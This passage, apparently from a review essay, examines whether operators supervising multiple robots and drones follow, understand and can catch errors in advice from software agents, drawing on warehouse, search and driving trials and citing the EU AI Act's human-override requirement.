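Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, read the second experiment more favourably and conclude that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Putting the quickest repair first matched the best condition on every measure except overlooked victims, where it came in the middle, while each of the other two conditions was worst on at least one measure. But it did not produce the improvement the researchers had expected from queueing theory.

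These experiments don't contradict the results from Kraus's group, because the systems differed in important ways. The Pittsburgh system hid every other alarm until the operator had dealt with the current one or declared the robot dead. It also ranked only failures, while Kraus's agent ranked sightings as well and could suggest moves that no robot had asked for. Lewis and colleagues suspect that people lose efficiency when a system decides when they switch tasks. If so, optional advice may work better than a forced queue, though neither group compared the two. The experiments do show that cutting the list to one well-chosen item isn't enough by itself to improve a search.

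*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that the quality of prompts matters. It compared fixed rules for requesting help with a learned policy. One fixed rule has a robot call the operator if it has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The learned policy calls when human help is likely to be useful and the robot is unlikely to make progress alone. In trials with people, the learned policy improved exploration, reduced unnecessary alerts, and helped novices without making experts perform worse. Both conditions gave alerts, so the benefit came from better timing. But each person supervised only one robot, so the policy never had to choose between robots.

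No outside group appears to have repeated the search or warehouse trials, although Kraus's group released its simulations and agents for others to use.

### Can one person run more robots?

Operators in the trials achieved more with ten robots when they had an advising agent. The trials did not test whether an agent helps people control more robots, because every operator had ten, with or without the agent. Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless conclude in both the 2015 paper and the 2017 article that advising agents are essential for enabling operators to control more robots at once. In their 2016 warehouse paper, they left larger teams to future work.

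Better results with ten robots don't guarantee that a person could handle fifteen. The delegation system RoboLeader also sped up missions, yet its larger teams still did worse than its smaller ones. An advising agent might let an operator supervise more robots by saving the time she spends choosing between them. But each extra robot would also bring more repairs and more sightings to check, and she would still have to do that work herself.

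The drone study's only evidence on this question is the operators' opinions. After their missions, operators estimated that they could manage an average of 7.54 drones well with the agent and 6.83 without it. The 0.7-drone difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.039), but the p-value would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test. Both averages are above six, the most drones anyone in the study had flown.

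The most direct support for the claim comes from simulations done outside Kraus's group. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006) proposed an algorithm for deciding which robot the operator should attend to next. In the simulations, it reduced the robots' total downtime and increased the number that one operator could supervise. So a better order can, in principle, let one operator supervise more robots, at least when the operator follows the schedule.

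## Did operators follow the advice, and what does that mean for human oversight?

Operators followed most of the advice. In the search and warehouse trials, the agent kept talking to them through a headset and they could switch it off at any time, but none did. In the search, they followed more than 95% of the advice, with no clear change over the session. Acceptance rates varied more in the warehouse, where Rosenfeld and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted if the worker carried it out while it was still on the screen.

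| Agent | Students | Advice accepted | Orders packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Computer science | 91.6% | 23.8 |
| Two-step | Computer science | 80.6% | 25 |
| Two-step | Other subjects | 98.6% | 18.4 |
| Three-step | Other subjects | 98.4% | 21.2 |

The two groups of students worked on different sequences of orders, so their packing scores can't be compared. Within the computer science group, the agent that produced better results had a significantly lower acceptance rate (p < 0.05). For the drone agent, Barr and colleagues report only that operators followed most of its recommendations.

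Operators sometimes leave a suggestion unaccepted because they were too slow or overlooked it, rather than because they refused it. The warehouse agent replaces its suggestion whenever a better one comes up, so a worker who meant to follow the old one but was too slow still lowers the acceptance rate. In an early version of the drone interface, the agent's messages had their own tab, and operators often missed important ones because they felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts in the other tab.

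Acceptance also does not show that the advice caused the action. Filling all 26 warehouse orders takes 38 unloadings and 26 packings, and the agent made about 56 suggestions per session. The worker would probably have done many of the suggested jobs eventually, so the agent mainly affected their order. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report how often people without an agent did what it would have suggested, so the acceptance rates have no baseline.

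The drone study gives better evidence that advice changed what people did. Operators with the agent made an average of 6.75 changes to settings and difficulty ratings, 4.25 of which came directly from its advice. The other 2.5 are close to the 2.25 that operators made without the agent, so people who had the agent seem to have followed its advice in addition to making their own changes.

### Do people follow only what they understand?

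Rosenfeld and colleagues had not expected the better warehouse agent to have the lower acceptance rate. They suggest that people are bad at planning several steps ahead, so the students sometimes ignored a suggestion because they couldn't see its point. The wording of the advice fits this explanation. Some of the search agent's suggestions included a reason, such as "Spread the robots around, they are too close to each other", but a warehouse suggestion to unload a certain item at a certain station didn't mention the later step that made it worthwhile.

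The 2016 warehouse paper claims that people prefer advice they understand, and cites an experiment in *When Suboptimal Rules* (Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues, 2015). The researchers recruited 300 people online to play one of two games. Some got no advice, some got the best possible advice, and some got advice that the researchers had shifted towards what people find intuitive.

In one game, the player makes an offer for a company. The seller knows its value, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and accepts any offer above that value. The company is worth x times as much to the player. Suppose x is 1.6 and the player offers 60. If the seller accepts, the company's value must be below 60 and is 30 on average, so the player has paid 60 for something worth 48 to them on average. The same reasoning applies to any offer, so the best offer is 0 when x is below 2 and 100 when x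 is above 2. Most people don't see this, and without advice, 36% of players offered 60 or more when x was 1.6.

The best advice in that case is to offer 0, and the shifted advice was to offer about 11. The shifted advice worked better overall. When x was below 2, 40% of offers from players who had the shifted advice were within 10 of the best offer, compared with 35% from players who had the best advice. When x was above 2, the figures were 64% and 43%. Shifted advice also improved people's estimates in the other game, which asked for the chance that two students in a class share a birthday.

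Both advisors gave the same advice when x was exactly 1 or 3, but people made better offers in those rounds if their advisor gave shifted advice in the other rounds. Elmalech and colleagues think those people had come to trust their advisor more.

They propose that an agent should weigh the benefit of its advice against the chance that the person will ignore it:

expected gain = chance of acceptance × (value of the advice − value of what the person would do otherwise)

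MYAO leaves out the chance of acceptance. If that chance were counted, the computer science students' acceptance rates would favour the one-step agent unless each of the two-step agent's suggestions brought at least 14% more benefit. The two-step agent produced better results, so its advice was apparently good enough to make up for the suggestions people ignored. The games support the idea that people resist advice they find unintuitive, but in the warehouse the simpler advice did not lead to better results.

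A warehouse worker also gets far more suggestions than a player who makes five or ten decisions. In *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, Levy and Sarne (2016) questioned whether methods designed for a single decision would work for repeated ones. They built two advisors for repeated use, one to raise people's profits and one to raise their satisfaction. In tests with hundreds of people, each achieved its goal and did at least as well on the other goal as the alternatives, which included the best possible advice and shifted advice designed for one-off use. Kraus, Azaria, Gal and colleagues argued in *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* that an agent that advises someone repeatedly has to consider how its advice will affect that person's later decisions. MYAO does not do this, so it can't account for how a puzzling suggestion now might make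 the operator less willing to listen later.

Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the third warehouse group weakens their explanation that operators accept advice more when they understand the agent. This group's students came from subjects other than computer science and had no obvious advantage in understanding the two-step agent, yet they followed 98.6% of its advice, compared with 80.6% for the computer science students. They followed the three-step agent just as closely, although it plans further ahead and should be harder to understand. The researchers suggest that less technical students relied on the advice whatever it was, or that the new sequence of orders was harder and made everyone more dependent on help. Both the students and the sequence were different in this group, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

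### Paying people to follow advice

The worst warehouse scores came from the 30 students whom the group had paid to follow all the advice of the simple first-come, first-served agent during the timing sessions. They packed fewer than eight orders on average.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compare this with more than 20 orders in all the later trials. That slightly overstates the later results, since students from other subjects averaged 18.4 with the two-step agent, but even 18.4 is more than twice as many. They attribute the low score to the simple advice combined with the payment for following it. At half a shekel per suggestion and the later rate of about 56 suggestions per session, following advice would have earned the students 28 shekels, compared with 26 for packing every order at one shekel each.

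This was not a controlled comparison, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from the bonus. No group had the simple advice without the bonus, or better advice with it, and the computer science students' later scores came from their second attempt. The result does show that people can follow every suggestion and still do badly. An employer who rewarded operators for following the software's suggestions would give them a reason to follow poor advice, and the acceptance rate would no longer indicate whether they found the advice helpful.

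### Keeping up and catching mistakes

Human oversight can mean keeping up with many machines, answering their requests and directing them where they are needed. It can also mean being able to notice a machine's mistake and stop it. An advising agent could improve one while weakening the other, for instance if it helps the operator get through more work but she stops checking its advice.

The trials measured how well operators kept up. None of the multi-robot trials deliberately included wrong advice, so they can't show whether operators would have caught it. High acceptance could be justified trust in an agent that is usually right, or it could be over-reliance, which means following a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

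The acceptance rate doesn't show whether operators are catching bad advice. Suppose one suggestion in ten is wrong. An operator who rejects only the wrong suggestions will accept 90% of the advice. An operator who rejects one suggestion in ten at random will also accept 90%, but she will carry out about nine-tenths of the wrong suggestions.

The warehouse figures allow a rough estimate of how often people accepted inferior advice. In testing, the one-step and two-step agents agreed about 80% of the time. If they agreed as often during the trials, the two-step agent would have replaced about 20% of the one-step agent's suggestions. The computer science students left only 8.4% of the one-step agent's suggestions undone, so on that assumption they must have followed more than half of those that the better agent would have replaced.

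Students from other subjects were even less selective. They left only 1.4% of the two-step agent's suggestions undone, although the three-step agent disagreed with it more than 15% of the time. Even if the three-step agent would have replaced every suggestion they left undone, they still followed at least nine-tenths of the suggestions it would have replaced.

These errors were not dangerous, and a busy worker could hardly be expected to notice that another packing order would be slightly faster. Following imperfect advice was also reasonable, because the computer science students did better with the one-step agent than with no agent. But the estimate suggests that people didn't filter out the weaker suggestions very well.

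The designs still leave important decisions to the operator. In the drone study, she has to interpret the intelligence messages and approve each sighting of a suspected victim, since the software can mistake rocks and tree limbs for people. Both tasks give her a reason to think for herself. However, approving sightings is a check on the image-recognition software and does not test whether she would notice bad advice from the agent.

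Trabelsi and colleagues, including Kraus, describe the human's freedom to refuse advice as an extra check on each decision. In their remote-driving system, the human is accountable for the final choice, which they say makes the advising agent's task somewhat easier than a fully self-driving car's. They also warn that incorrect or excessive advice can increase the driver's workload.

Refusal works as a check only if the person has time to judge the advice. In the overtaking task, the agent tells the driver to slow down when she is less than two seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. She can see that vehicle, so the reason for the advice may be obvious, but she has little time to question it. Trabelsi and colleagues think advice to overtake is harder to assess than advice to stop at a traffic light, because it depends on the positions and speeds of several vehicles. They suggest showing the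 agent's confidence with its advice, but note that this could add to the driver's workload.

People can miss a subtle mistake even when they have only one robot to watch. In one of the tunnel scenarios that Jiang and colleagues tested, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few of the 27 participants noticed and corrected it. The robot was still moving, so there was no obvious sign of trouble.

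Confidence did not reliably indicate skill in that study either. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experts 6.8, while people with intermediate experience averaged 4.2. Yet across all the scenarios, robots did not cover a significantly larger area after a novice intervened than when left alone. A confident novice might therefore be as likely to reject good advice as bad advice.

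### When the advice is wrong

Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Chen, Barnes and Kenny on how unreliable automation affects people supervising several ground robots, but they did not include a similar condition in their own trials.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reviews earlier research on other tasks, which suggests that automation may leave people worse off than no automation if it is right less than about 70–75% of the time. People often use flawed aids anyway, to save mental effort for other work. That is a particular risk for someone running ten robots, who uses an advising agent because she has too much to attend to. According to the same review, people also often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, so over-reliance isn't inevitable.

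A heavy workload may also make it harder to learn when to trust an aid. In the study reported in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants had only one task, classifying vessels. The paper suggests, but does not test, that people with several tasks might stop tracking how well the automation is doing and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. Time pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites research by Hermanns and Teubner, who found that time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially when the task was complex or the AI's advice was unreliable.

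Evidence from human-robot teams is more limited. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) modelled both the people and the robots in software. The simulated people trusted an unreliable robot more than any other, although it succeeded at only 33% of its tasks. Their average trust score for it was 73, compared with 61 for a reliable robot under a high workload. This shows that over-trust can arise from plausible assumptions, but the result depends on the rules the researchers gave the simulated people.

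People over-trusted a robot in *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a home healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot, and many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. This happened whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency.

That last result matters for Kraus's research on explanations. With Kayla Boggess and Lu Feng, she has developed methods for explaining a robot team's behaviour and decisions to the person working with it. A later paper with Feng and others is about explaining advice in repeated decisions. If operators ignore good advice because they don't understand it, explanations could help. But an explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice won't necessarily help them notice when it is wrong. To test whether it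 does, researchers would have to measure how often people accept bad advice as well as good.

### Rules and current practice

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Kraus's agents meet the first requirement because the operator can ignore their advice or switch them off. The trials provide little evidence on automation bias, because an operator who is free to refuse advice may still never question it.

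*GURU* describes US regulations for small civil drones, under which one person needs a waiver to fly, or be the pilot in command of, more than one aircraft at a time. A search like the one Barr and colleagues simulated, with one operator and six drones, would therefore need a waiver if the operator counted as the pilot of all six.

In 2019, DARPA said that military drones similarly had at least one operator each. Its CODE programme tested having one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including when communications were down and GPS was unavailable. A commander who loses contact with the aircraft can't veto their next move, so she has to set limits beforehand on what they may do.

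Newer software further reduces the work of giving instructions. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a single sentence from the operator produces routes for up to five drones, so her input doesn't grow with the size of the team. She still has to check the planned routes before launch and the images the drones report afterwards. No people took part in the tests, but the system could leave an operator with dozens of images to inspect even when it had found the incident. The study suggests ranking the images by score and grouping similar ones. That would help her keep up, but she would be less likely to reach a real incident if the software gave it a low score.
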